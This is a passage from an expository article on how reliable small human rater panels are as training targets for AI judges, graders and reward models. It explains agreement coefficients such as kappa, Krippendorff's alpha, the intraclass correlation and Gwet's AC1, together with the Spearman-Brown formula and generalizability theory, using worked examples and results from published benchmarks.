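# Reliability of small annotator panels as training targets for automated evaluators

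## From human ratings to an automated evaluator

An automated evaluator is a model that scores the outputs of AI systems in place of people. Some evaluators, called judges, are general language models prompted to give a verdict. Others are graders, which developers have fine-tuned on examples of graded work, or reward models, which give each output a single score that a second model is trained to increase. The standard an evaluator applies usually comes from people, and because people are slow and expensive, it often rests on the ratings of only three to ten of them. Psychologists and exam boards studied the reliability of small groups of markers long before language models existed, but now a model fitted to such a group's ratings may issue millions of verdicts in the group's place.

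### From a mark to a training target

An item is one thing to rate, such as an AI answer to a user's prompt. A rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler") reads the item and gives it a mark. The developer combines the marks from a group of raters, the panel, into an aggregate, such as an average, a majority verdict or a percentage. The aggregate is the training target, the number or label that the evaluator has to reproduce when it receives the item.

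An invented example makes this concrete. A company has 200 answers from its AI assistant. The same 5 raters read all 200, an arrangement that statisticians call a crossed design, and for each answer they settle one yes/no question: is it acceptable? That yields 1,000 marks, of which 720, or 72%, are "acceptable". Write $y_{ij} = 1$ if rater $j$ accepts answer $i$, and 0 if not. The acceptance percentage of answer $i$ is then

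$$a_i = \frac{100}{5}\,(y_{i1} + y_{i2} + y_{i3} + y_{i4} + y_{i5}),$$

which can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100.

The overall 72% could come from very different sets of targets. All five raters might accept 144 answers and reject the other 56, or 120 answers might get four accepting votes out of five and the other 80 might get three. Both patterns give 720 accepting votes out of 1,000. If the company takes a majority vote, the first pattern yields 56 examples of bad answers for training and the second yields none.

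Each acceptance percentage is an estimate of the true acceptance rate, the share of the whole rater population that would mark the answer acceptable. Nobody observes this rate directly. The rater population is everyone whose judgment the panel stands in for, and the company has to decide who that is. If answer 17 explains a drug interaction, perhaps 90% of customers and 40% of pharmacists would accept it, and each figure would be correct for its population. Five raters can estimate one of these rates to the extent that they resemble a sample from that population, but five colleagues from one office may not resemble any population the company cares about.

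### Panels in published work

Panels of this size are common. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested whether a model trained only on answers, with the instructions removed, would still follow instructions. They employed three undergraduates to rate the 22,540 responses that 28 model versions gave to 805 test instructions. The possible ratings were "Acceptable (Excellent)", "Acceptable (Sufficient)" and "Not Acceptable", and a response could miss minor requirements and still count as sufficient.

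Specialist work leads to smaller samples. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as making valuation spreadsheets and pitch presentations. To find out what a benchmark score means in practice, the team had 21 bankers give 172 ratings of AI-made deliverables, on a scale from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it is). No deliverable received a 5, so the team also counted 4, "needs light edits", as acceptable. When one banker gave one of the better ratings, a second banker agreed well under half the time.

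Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to game development, and asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. Evaluators compared each AI deliverable with a human professional's and chose one of three grades, two of which count as acceptance. The majority of up to three evaluations decided whether the deliverable was accepted. The best agent of 2025 had an acceptance rate of 2.5%. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, though high agreement is easy to reach when almost every deliverable fails. Agreement fell to 56.9% when the question was which of two AI deliverables was better (ties allowed), compared with 33% by chance. People did all the grading because Mazeika and colleagues considered it beyond automated systems at the time, but an automated evaluator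 for this kind of work would need such human verdicts as its training targets.

Each of these teams reduced a longer scale to accepted or not accepted, but they set different cutoffs. Acceptable work could have small omissions for the students and could need light edits for the bankers, while the freelance projects had to match a professional's finished work. An evaluator fitted to one of these definitions would give wrong answers under another, even if the raters made no mistakes.

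### What developers do with the ratings

The most direct use of ratings is to fit a model's weights. The developer shows the model each item $x_i$, compares its output $f_\theta(x_i)$ with the target $t_i$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the total error

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, t_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the gap between output and target. Reward models and fine-tuned graders come about in this way. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a feature of good answers from a feature that these particular raters happen to like. If it helps to predict the target, the training rewards it. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters, trace a shift away from the assumption of one correct label per item and towards models that predict each rater's mark, or the whole spread of marks.

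A developer can also tune a judge's instructions or settings without changing its weights. An and colleagues needed a judge that could tell whether a model had refused an unsafe request. A plain instruction worked badly because some responses open with a refusal and then supply the dangerous information. They wrote a longer prompt that spelled out such cases and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the judge then classified 98.33% of 120 test examples correctly. A simpler form of tuning is to choose a passing score. In *BankerToolBench*, an automated verifier checks each deliverable against a long list of pass/fail criteria and produces a score out of 100. Lau and colleagues used the 172 banker ratings to set the passing score at 80. Deliverables above that score were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable to a banker as deliverables below it.

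Finally, researchers can use human ratings to check a finished evaluator. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark of disability bias in language models, compared its judge with the mean score of three annotators on 1,200 responses. To check its verifier, *BankerToolBench* had two bankers independently mark 1,356 criteria and a third person resolve their disagreements. The verifier matched the resolved answers 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time, and Lau and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as a trained human grader. The two percentages are not quite comparable, since the resolved answers should contain fewer errors than one banker's. The bankers themselves match the resolved answers 90.9% and 85.8% of the time, but those figures are slightly inflated because their own marks went into the answers. The verifier's accuracy is probably close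 to theirs.

The same ratings should not be used for two of these purposes at once. For example, the team chose the cut-off that maximized the ratio, then reported the resulting 3.35 above on the same ratings. It compared this with the corresponding figure for two bankers, 3.68, which had not been maximized in this way. The cut-off would probably give a somewhat lower ratio on new ratings.

### Why raters disagree

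A panel needs several raters because raters disagree. Xu and Jurgens attribute disagreement to the material, the task and the people, and they separate random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes real errors, such as a misread instruction, from legitimate differences in judgment. Four causes of disagreement matter for the company with its 200 answers, and they need different remedies.

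One kind of rating error is the slip. For example, a tired rater marks an answer acceptable because she misses a wrong date that she would have caught on another day. Such slips seem to be common. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of that inconsistency must be due to uncertainty about borderline cases.

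Another is rater severity, a tendency to be stricter or more lenient than others on everything. Suppose four of the five raters each accept 77% of the answers and the last accepts 52%. The average is 72%. If the company replaces the strict rater with another like the first four, the average rises to 77% even though the answers are the same. Severity seems to depend partly on personality. In research that Xu and Jurgens review, more agreeable and conscientious raters tend to be more lenient.

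A stable difference in preference affects only some answers. Suppose one of the five raters dislikes bulleted lists and rejects any answer that uses them. Perhaps one person in fifty in the rater population feels this way, so a list should lower the acceptance rate of an otherwise sound answer by 2 percentage points. On this panel, it lowers the rate by 20. Unlike severity, which moves the scores of all answers up or down together, a preference changes which answers score higher than others, so training on these targets rewards an evaluator for marking lists down.

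The last cause of disagreement is an ambiguous question. Suppose a user asks for "a quick summary" of a contract and gets an accurate one that runs to a full page. Asked whether the summary is acceptable, some raters take that to mean correct and others take it to mean that the user got what she asked for. Both readings are fair. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two human raters agreed well on whether an answer was right, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement dropped to 0.41 when they had to name one of 13 types of error, mostly because the guideline didn't settle questions such as whether a different but valid answer needed its own label.

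Harm ratings have the same problem. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people judging the intent behind conversations disagreed in about 301 of every 1,000 cases for non-violent crime, against 43 for harassment. Three language models using one detailed written definition disagreed in only 84 of every 1,000 non-violent crime cases. This suggests that a more detailed definition removes some of the disagreement, although the models may also agree because they share a misreading. Some items are hard for both people and models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models' labels with one person's, separating texts on which two other people agreed from those on which they did not. In the studies with more reliable labels, average agreement between the models and that person was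 about 0.89 on the first group and 0.66 on the second.

### What averaging removes

A simple model shows why slips differ from the rest. Let rater $j$'s impression of answer $i$ be

$$x_{ij} = q_i + s_j + d_{ij} + e_{ij},$$

and let the rater mark the answer acceptable when the impression is above some fixed line. Here $q_i$ is how the answer strikes the rater population on average, $s_j$ is the rater's leniency, $d_{ij}$ is the rater's stable reaction to this answer (through a preference or a reading of the question), and $e_{ij}$ is the slip. A slip is a new draw every time someone gives a mark. If each rater independently gets an otherwise clear answer wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. The company could achieve something similar by asking the same five people to rate the answers again on several later days.

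Having the same raters score an answer again does not reduce the other terms, because a strict rater is strict each time. Adding more answers does not help with severity either, because the average of the five values of $s_j$ is the same for every answer. Only different or additional raters change that average. The same holds for preferences and for how raters read an ambiguous question, except that the company can also rewrite the question, which may bring the readings closer together.

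Averaging ratings cancels out oversights only when raters make them independently, and experts with the same training may overlook the same thing. Lau and colleagues had bankers compare pairs of AI deliverables and later asked them about points they might have forgotten. Many admitted missing critical checks, such as whether the key numbers in a spreadsheet came from live formulas or had been typed in. If most of a panel misses that check, averaging their ratings won't correct the oversight.

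Labels can depend on who does the rating. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a collection of paired AI answers in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each picked the better answer or declared a tie. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of that gap would appear even between two pairs from the same pool, because two people fairly often agree by chance, but two raters of each kind per item are too few to estimate how much. The ranking of the six models in the collection was the same under either set of labels because differences on single items largely cancelled in the averages. That cancellation helps when the labels are used to rank models, but not when they are used to train an evaluator item by item.

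Jha also ran three language-model judges on the collection, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Whether a judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans provided the labels. Jha suggests that reward models inherit this difference, but he did not train one on either pool's labels, so this is a plausible conjecture.

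The company with 200 answers can largely average out its five raters' slips, but not their standards. When does an evaluator fitted to their marks give verdicts that hold for more than these five people?

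## What agreement coefficients measure

If a company's five raters cannot agree with one another, an evaluator trained on their ratings is unlikely to satisfy anyone else. Developers therefore tend to report how well their raters agree before they train on the ratings. The choice of agreement coefficient matters because one coefficient can be near 1 and another below 0 for the same ratings.

### Raw agreement and kappa

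Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs that give the same item the same mark. Five raters form ten pairs. All ten match when the raters are unanimous, six match when one rater dissents, and four match on a 3–2 split. Suppose that 100 of the company's 200 answers get five acceptances, 30 get four, 20 get three, 10 get two, 20 get one and 20 get none, which again makes 720 accepting marks. Raw agreement is then 81%.

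Raters would match fairly often even if they never read the answers. Two people who each accept 72% of answers at random will both accept an answer about 52% of the time and both reject it about 8% of the time, so they match on 60%. Kappa coefficients take this chance agreement out:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For the company, kappa is $(0.81 - 0.597)/(1 - 0.597) = 0.53$.

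Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Its $P_e$ is the product of the two raters' rates for each category, summed over all categories, $\sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$. Fleiss's kappa, which gave the 0.53 above, works for any number of raters. Its $P_e$ uses their pooled rates, $\sum_k p_k^2$, so different people may rate different items. In the earlier pattern, where 120 answers got four accepting votes and 80 got three, raw agreement is 52%, but Fleiss's kappa is −0.19 because the votes vary less from answer to answer than they would by chance.

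Neither version distinguishes small disagreements from large ones, so ordered grades need a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when grades are close. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of software that writes up doctors' consultations, compared a physician's severity grades for 20 facts with those of machine graders. The grades matched on 14, or 70%. Counting an adjacent grade as half a match raises this to 85%, while weighted kappa is 0.63. With only 20 facts, the 95% interval for that kappa runs from 0.32 to 0.86, which covers weak to excellent agreement.

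### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between marks that different raters gave the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two marks in the data. For categories, the difference is 0 if two marks match and 1 if they don't. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers judge ten items and agree on six. Of their 20 marks, 14 are zeros and 6 are ones, so two marks drawn at random from the pool would differ 44.2% of the time. The observers differ 40% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance, so alpha is just $1 - 0.400/0.442 = 0.095$.

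Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some skip items. It also works with ranks and numerical scores if the analyst chooses a suitable measure of difference. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers give 12 items values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are unordered categories, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are numbers with equal spacing. The last two are higher because most disagreements are between neighboring values. On the company's yes/no marks, alpha is 0.53, the same as Fleiss's kappa. The two formulas differ only by a correction for small samples, which is negligible with 1,000 marks.

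The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores from raters who all judge the same items. It splits the variance in the scores into a part that comes from the items, a part that comes from the raters' severity, and a remainder. There are two main versions for a single rater:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

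Analysts estimate the three variances from a table of $N$ items and $K$ raters:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{item}} = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{K}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{N}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = MS_E.$$

The mean squares $MS_I$ and $MS_R$ measure how much scores vary between items and between raters, and $MS_E$ measures the remaining variation. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation to compare people's scores with language models' scores.

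Suppose one rater scores three answers 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and another scores them 5, 7 and 9. Both put the answers in the same order with the same gaps between them, so consistency is 1. Absolute agreement is only 0.67 because the second rater always scores two points higher. Consistency is enough if both raters judge every answer and the scores are only used to tell which answers are better. If there is a passing score of 6, the raters disagree about whether the middle answer passes, so absolute agreement matters. It also matters when different people rate different answers, since an answer may then score higher because it went to the more generous rater.

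### When most answers pass

Kappa causes the most confusion when most outputs are acceptable, as they are for a good AI assistant. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. They both accept 90 and disagree on the other 10, with each rater being the stricter one five times. In a second batch of 100, they both accept 45, both reject 45, and disagree on 10, again with each rater being the stricter one five times.

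| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 9.5% | 50% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| How often one rater's rejection matches the other's | 0% | 90% |

In the first batch each rater accepts 95 answers, so chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, slightly more than the 0.90 the raters achieved. Their ten rejections fell on ten different answers, which is about what one would expect if both had rejected answers at random. The batch therefore gives no evidence that the raters can recognize a bad answer, even though they agreed on nine answers out of ten, a result many people find paradoxical. The raters may be unable to recognize bad answers, or the batch may have contained hardly any, and one cannot tell which from kappa. In *Remote Labor Index*,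 two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the deliverables at random would have agreed 94% of the time, about as often as the real evaluators did.

The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 for lopsided data like these. He argued that raters guess only on some items, so kappa subtracts far too much when one category dominates. AC1 keeps the kappa formula but, for two categories, sets

$$P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

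where $\pi$ is the share of all marks that are acceptances. This can never exceed 0.5, and it approaches 0 as acceptance becomes nearly universal. The first batch then gets 0.89 instead of −0.05, and the company's 200 answers get 0.68 instead of 0.53.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. Two people who each accept 95% of answers at random, without reading any of them, would agree 90.5% of the time and get an AC1 of about 0.9. A high AC1 on acceptability data therefore shows that most labels match, but not that the raters can find the failures.

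Rare failures make the training labels worse too. Suppose two raters each judge correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. If half the answers are good, their kappa is 0.81. If 95% are good, it drops to 0.45, though the raters are just as skilled. The lower value is still a useful warning, because half of each rater's rejections in the second case are mistakes. If an evaluator were trained on one rater's marks, half of the answers it learned to treat as bad would be good. The company should therefore report how often raters agree on rejections alongside any single coefficient. It could also add more poor answers to the sample used to check its raters, though the resulting kappa would describe that sample rather than the company's normal traffic.

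### The customary thresholds

Researchers commonly want a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 and accept 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff set out both values in *Content Analysis*, his textbook on sorting texts and images into categories. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of the text-analysis program, lists 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as smallest acceptable values, citing the book's 2019 edition.

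Graders can have low agreement even when they share a rubric. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) had seven groups of four people grade 40 student programs with a shared rubric. The average alpha was 0.2 for correctness and under 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. Some of the disagreement came from graders being inconsistent with themselves. One program appeared twice, and of the 22 graders who did not notice the repeat, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

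The thresholds, including 0.80, are conventions that don't follow from the formula, and other conventions can classify the same coefficient differently. In Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, three language models classified the criteria of a medical benchmark. They agreed 80% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance, which gives a Fleiss's kappa of 0.43. This is moderate agreement on Landis and Koch's popular scale, but too low to support even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's standard. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how common failures are, so the two raters who are right 95% of the time pass the stricter threshold on one set of answers and miss the looser one on the other.

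The acceptable level of agreement should depend on what the labels are for. A company can tolerate a good deal of random disagreement if it is comparing two versions of its assistant over thousands of answers, but not if it is blocking individual answers based on a single label.

### How well people agree about AI outputs

In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, experts in each occupation compared an AI deliverable with a human professional's without being told which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). An expert's verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a win against a tie counts as half a match. Agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

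These figures are not corrected for chance. Graders who chose at random would score 50% if they picked each side equally often and never declared a tie, and about 56% if all three verdicts were equally common. Measured from those baselines, the experts are roughly 34% to 42% of the way to perfect agreement, and the automated grader is 23% to 31% of the way. These estimates are rough because the mix of verdicts differs between models, but they make the grader's shortfall look larger than the raw gap of five percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less applicable because the verdicts are ordered, but that objection does not hold for alpha, which has a version for ordered data. They also found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win, and such one-sided verdicts raise raw agreement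 by themselves.

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, has physicians decide whether an AI's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the answer-criterion pairs, nearly all of which were judged by two physicians. Taking raw agreement as about 77.5% and chance agreement as about 65% gives a kappa of roughly 0.37. By the same estimate, when one physician marks a criterion as not met, a second agrees only about half the time, compared with about 85% of the time when the first marks it as met.

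So agreement on failures is much weaker than the raw figure suggests. This probably also explains why the benchmark's developers report lower agreement between physicians, at 55% to 75%. Their main measure, macro F1, weights failures and passes equally, and physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

The causes of these disagreements are harder to identify. How severely each physician marks seems to matter little, since differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, compared with 15.8% for differences between criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas treat most of the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgment, but their statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so that share must also include real differences in quality between answers. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question was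 ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. Writing clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Scales and pooled results

The range of the rating scale may also affect agreement. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range. The absolute-agreement ICC between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. When each model was compared with the students separately, five of the six also agreed least on the 0–10 scale.

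Li and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the scale as a design choice and report it. That seems right, but the case for 0–5 is weaker. There is no obvious reason why 0–10 should do worse than both a narrower and a wider range when fractions are available. The best scale also varied between benchmarks, so a team choosing a scale should test it on its own items.

The differences between benchmarks were much larger than those between scales. On the 0–5 scale, the pooled ICC was 0.853, but the ICC was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same and 0.517 for judging open-ended answers. Agreement among the models was similarly uneven, and the reliability of their average was 0.944 on the pooled items but only 0.573 on summaries. The students' average was highly reliable throughout, but an average of 12 people is more reliable than any one of them, so this is little evidence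 of how reliable a single student is. Li and colleagues attribute the high pooled figures to the more objective tasks, which dominate the total variance. The pooled result would badly mislead a company whose assistant writes open-ended answers.

The ICC depends on the spread of the scores, much as kappa depends on the acceptance rate. The students' and models' averages differed by 8.5% of the scale on the open-ended answers and by 10.2% on the sentence pairs, yet the ICC was far lower on the open-ended answers. Presumably most of the open-ended answers got similar scores, so even small errors were large compared with the differences between answers.

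### Agreement without validity

When raters judge answers independently and agree more often than chance, their agreement supports the claim that they are responding to something in common, but it does not show what that is. This is true even if the company chooses a sensible coefficient, checks rejections separately and still finds excellent agreement. The usual argument that the labels must then be good assumes that the raters are responding to the quality the labels are supposed to record.

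Raters can agree because they share an error. If all five raters on a panel mistake a confident tone for accuracy, they will agree that a fluent but false answer is acceptable. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) make this point in *Beyond Agreement*, a position paper on training data for educational AI. They cite research by Wang and colleagues, who compared annotators' labels with expert labels instead of with each other. Wang and colleagues found that high agreement sometimes hid superficial judgments, particularly when the annotators had the same biases or lacked knowledge of the subject.

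Annotators may also agree on something too narrow. The company could replace "Is this answer acceptable?" with "Does this answer cite a source and stay under 200 words?" and get almost perfect agreement, but a short answer with a citation and a dangerous mistake would then pass. Thomas and colleagues warn that developers who use agreement as the test of good labels may end up with shallow ones. Messer and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies of grading rubrics that found a similar trade-off in education. Detailed, topic-specific rubrics can make grading more reliable, but open-ended tasks can't always be restricted enough for high reliability without losing validity.

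The assumption of independence can fail as well. Thomas and colleagues describe a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts relabeled examples where language models had disagreed with the original labels. The experts' kappa was 0.486 before they discussed their differences and 0.851 afterwards. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the higher kappa is not evidence of that, because people who settle their disagreements will agree. Only the first figure measures how well two experts agree when they work independently.

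Better evidence about validity has to come from outside the panel. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, trainee tutors wrote open responses and answered multiple-choice questions on the same skills. Human grades for the open responses correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.42, and grades from two language models at 0.41 and 0.48. These correlations are modest, but they compare the grades with something other than another grader's opinion. The company could get similar evidence by having a specialist check the facts in a sample of accepted answers, or by finding out whether those answers solved the users' problems.

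## How many raters make a panel's average reliable

Raters who often disagree can still produce a reliable training target if the evaluator learns from their average. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, examined WordSim-353, a benchmark for which 13 people rated how similar 353 pairs of words are in meaning, from 1 to 10. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, but the average of all 13 had 0.95. Everyone who uses the benchmark uses the averages, so 0.95 is the reliability of their data. Wong and Paritosh point out that papers often report only the lower figure. They recommend reporting both, since the lower one still describes how well the rating process works.

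### Why averaging works

Suppose that 90% of the rater population would accept one of the company's answers and 50% would accept another. A single rater accepts only the better answer 45% of the time, accepts only the worse one 5% of the time, and gives both the same mark 50% of the time. If five raters judge both answers independently, the better one gets more acceptances 88% of the time and fewer 3% of the time. Adding raters partly cancels out the chance differences in who was chosen, while the underlying gap between the answers stays the same.

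To put this in a formula, treat each mark as the answer's true acceptance rate plus an error. The true rates have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ across answers and the errors have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$. The average of $K$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}/K$, so the share of variance in the averages that comes from real differences between answers is

$$R_K = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/K}.$$

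With one rater this is $R_1 = \sigma^2_{\text{item}}/(\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}})$. Multiplying the top and bottom of $R_K$ by $K$, and then dividing both by $\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}$, gives

$$R_K = \frac{K R_1}{1 + (K-1) R_1}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions, and here raters take the place of questions. Solving for $K$ gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability $R$:

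$$K = \frac{R}{1-R} \cdot \frac{1-R_1}{R_1}.$$

A reliability of 0.90 always takes more than twice as many raters as 0.80, because the factor $R/(1-R)$ is 9 for 0.90 and 4 for 0.80.

Wong and Paritosh tested the Spearman–Brown formula on two new sets of ratings for WordSim-353, which they collected on a crowdsourcing site with 13 ratings per word pair in each set. They averaged different numbers of ratings per pair within each set and measured how well the two sets of averages agreed. Krippendorff's alpha between the sets rose from 0.574 with single ratings to 0.940 with averages of 13. The formula predicted this rise closely from only two ratings per word pair. A company can therefore forecast the reliability of a larger panel from a small one, at least when it has several hundred items and the added raters resemble the original ones.

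The formula applies to averages, including acceptance percentages, but not to majority verdicts. Wong and Paritosh know of no formula that predicts the reliability of a majority vote from the reliability of single votes. If the company trains on majority verdicts, it can measure their reliability by having a second panel of five rate some of the same answers and computing kappa between the two panels' verdicts.

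### Variance components

The Spearman–Brown formula has only one error term, so it cannot separate a strict rater from a careless one. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, divides the error by source. In a G-study (generalizability study), an analyst uses existing ratings to estimate the variance from each source, called a variance component. In a D-study (decision study), the analyst uses these components to predict the reliability of an untried design, such as a panel twice as large.

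Suppose the company's raters agree less well than in the vote pattern that gave a kappa of 0.53. They still accept 72% of the answers overall, but individually they accept 58%, 68%, 72%, 76% and 86%. The mean squares come to about 0.35 for answers, 2.12 for raters and 0.15 for the remaining variation. With the formulas for the intraclass correlation, the G-study gives

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{item}} = \frac{0.35 - 0.15}{5} = 0.04, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} = \frac{2.12 - 0.15}{200} \approx 0.01, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = 0.15.$$

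An item variance of 0.04 means a standard deviation of 0.2, so the answers' true acceptance rates typically lie about 20 percentage points from the average. The residual of 0.15 is almost four times as large as the item variance. It combines slips with each rater's stable reactions to particular answers, and the company cannot separate them because each rater marked each answer only once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay markers, lists raters, tasks and occasions as sources of variance that generalizability theory can isolate. The company could isolate variance between occasions if its raters marked some answers again on another day.

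As with the intraclass correlation, differences in rater severity count as error when estimating absolute levels, but not when ranking answers that the whole panel marked. The D-study therefore uses $0.04/(0.04 + 0.15/K)$ for ranking and $0.04/(0.04 + 0.16/K)$ for absolute levels.

| Raters | Reliability for ranking answers | Reliability for absolute levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
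| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

A reliability of 0.57 means that if a second panel of five from the same population rated the same answers, the two sets of percentages would correlate at about 0.57. It takes 15 raters to reach 0.80 for ranking and 34 to reach 0.90. The right panel size varies by task because it depends on how reliable a single rater is. With the better agreement of the earlier vote pattern, five raters would reach about 0.85.

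The reliability the company should aim for is also unclear. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual thresholds for agreement between single raters should apply to averages.

The table understates the effect of severity. The average severity of five raters has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01/5}$, or about 4.5 percentage points, and this average shifts all 200 percentages in the same direction. If the company happened to recruit a strict panel, an evaluator that reproduced the panel's percentages would be too strict on every answer. Having the same five people rate more answers would not fix this, which matters when a company divides its budget between answers and raters. If different people rate different answers, the last column of the table also applies to ranking.

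The D-study also assumes that the remaining errors are independent across answers, but a stable preference such as the dislike of bulleted lists violates that assumption.

### Estimates from five raters

The company estimated its variance components from the same small panel it wants to assess. Its estimate of the severity variance comes from only five raters, which gives it four degrees of freedom, or four independent pieces of information. If severity follows a bell curve in the rater population, a 95% interval for its variance runs from about 0.003 to 0.09. At the low end, a typical rater's acceptance rate differs from the average by 6 percentage points, and at the high end by 30. The company therefore knows very little about how much its overall 72% would change with other raters.

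*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in benchmarks scored by language models. The error estimates have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, but the estimate of how much AI systems truly differ has one fewer degree of freedom than there are systems.

The estimate of reliability for ranking is more certain because it draws on 200 answers. Even so, a rough 95% interval for the company's 0.57 runs from 0.47 to 0.66. The company would need 23 raters to reach 0.80 if the true value were 0.47, and 11 if it were 0.66. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation again treats a rater's reactions to the 200 answers as independent. With only five raters, one person with strong and unusual tastes can change the estimate a good deal.

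Very small studies may not be able to separate the sources of error. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), which used two human raters and scores from 21 medical students, reported that it could not fully do so. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) advises researchers to run a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use, and to estimate from it how much each source contributes to the error. The paper is about automated pipelines, but its advice also applies to human panels. If the company expects to change its raters from month to month, its pilot should include many raters, even if each marks only a few answers.

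### More raters or more tasks

A study of language exams shows why adding raters sometimes improves reliability very little. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had 30 college students of Mandarin write two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The scores were meant to measure the students' writing ability, but a student who tells one story well may tell the next one badly, so the scores' errors came from the tasks as well as the raters.

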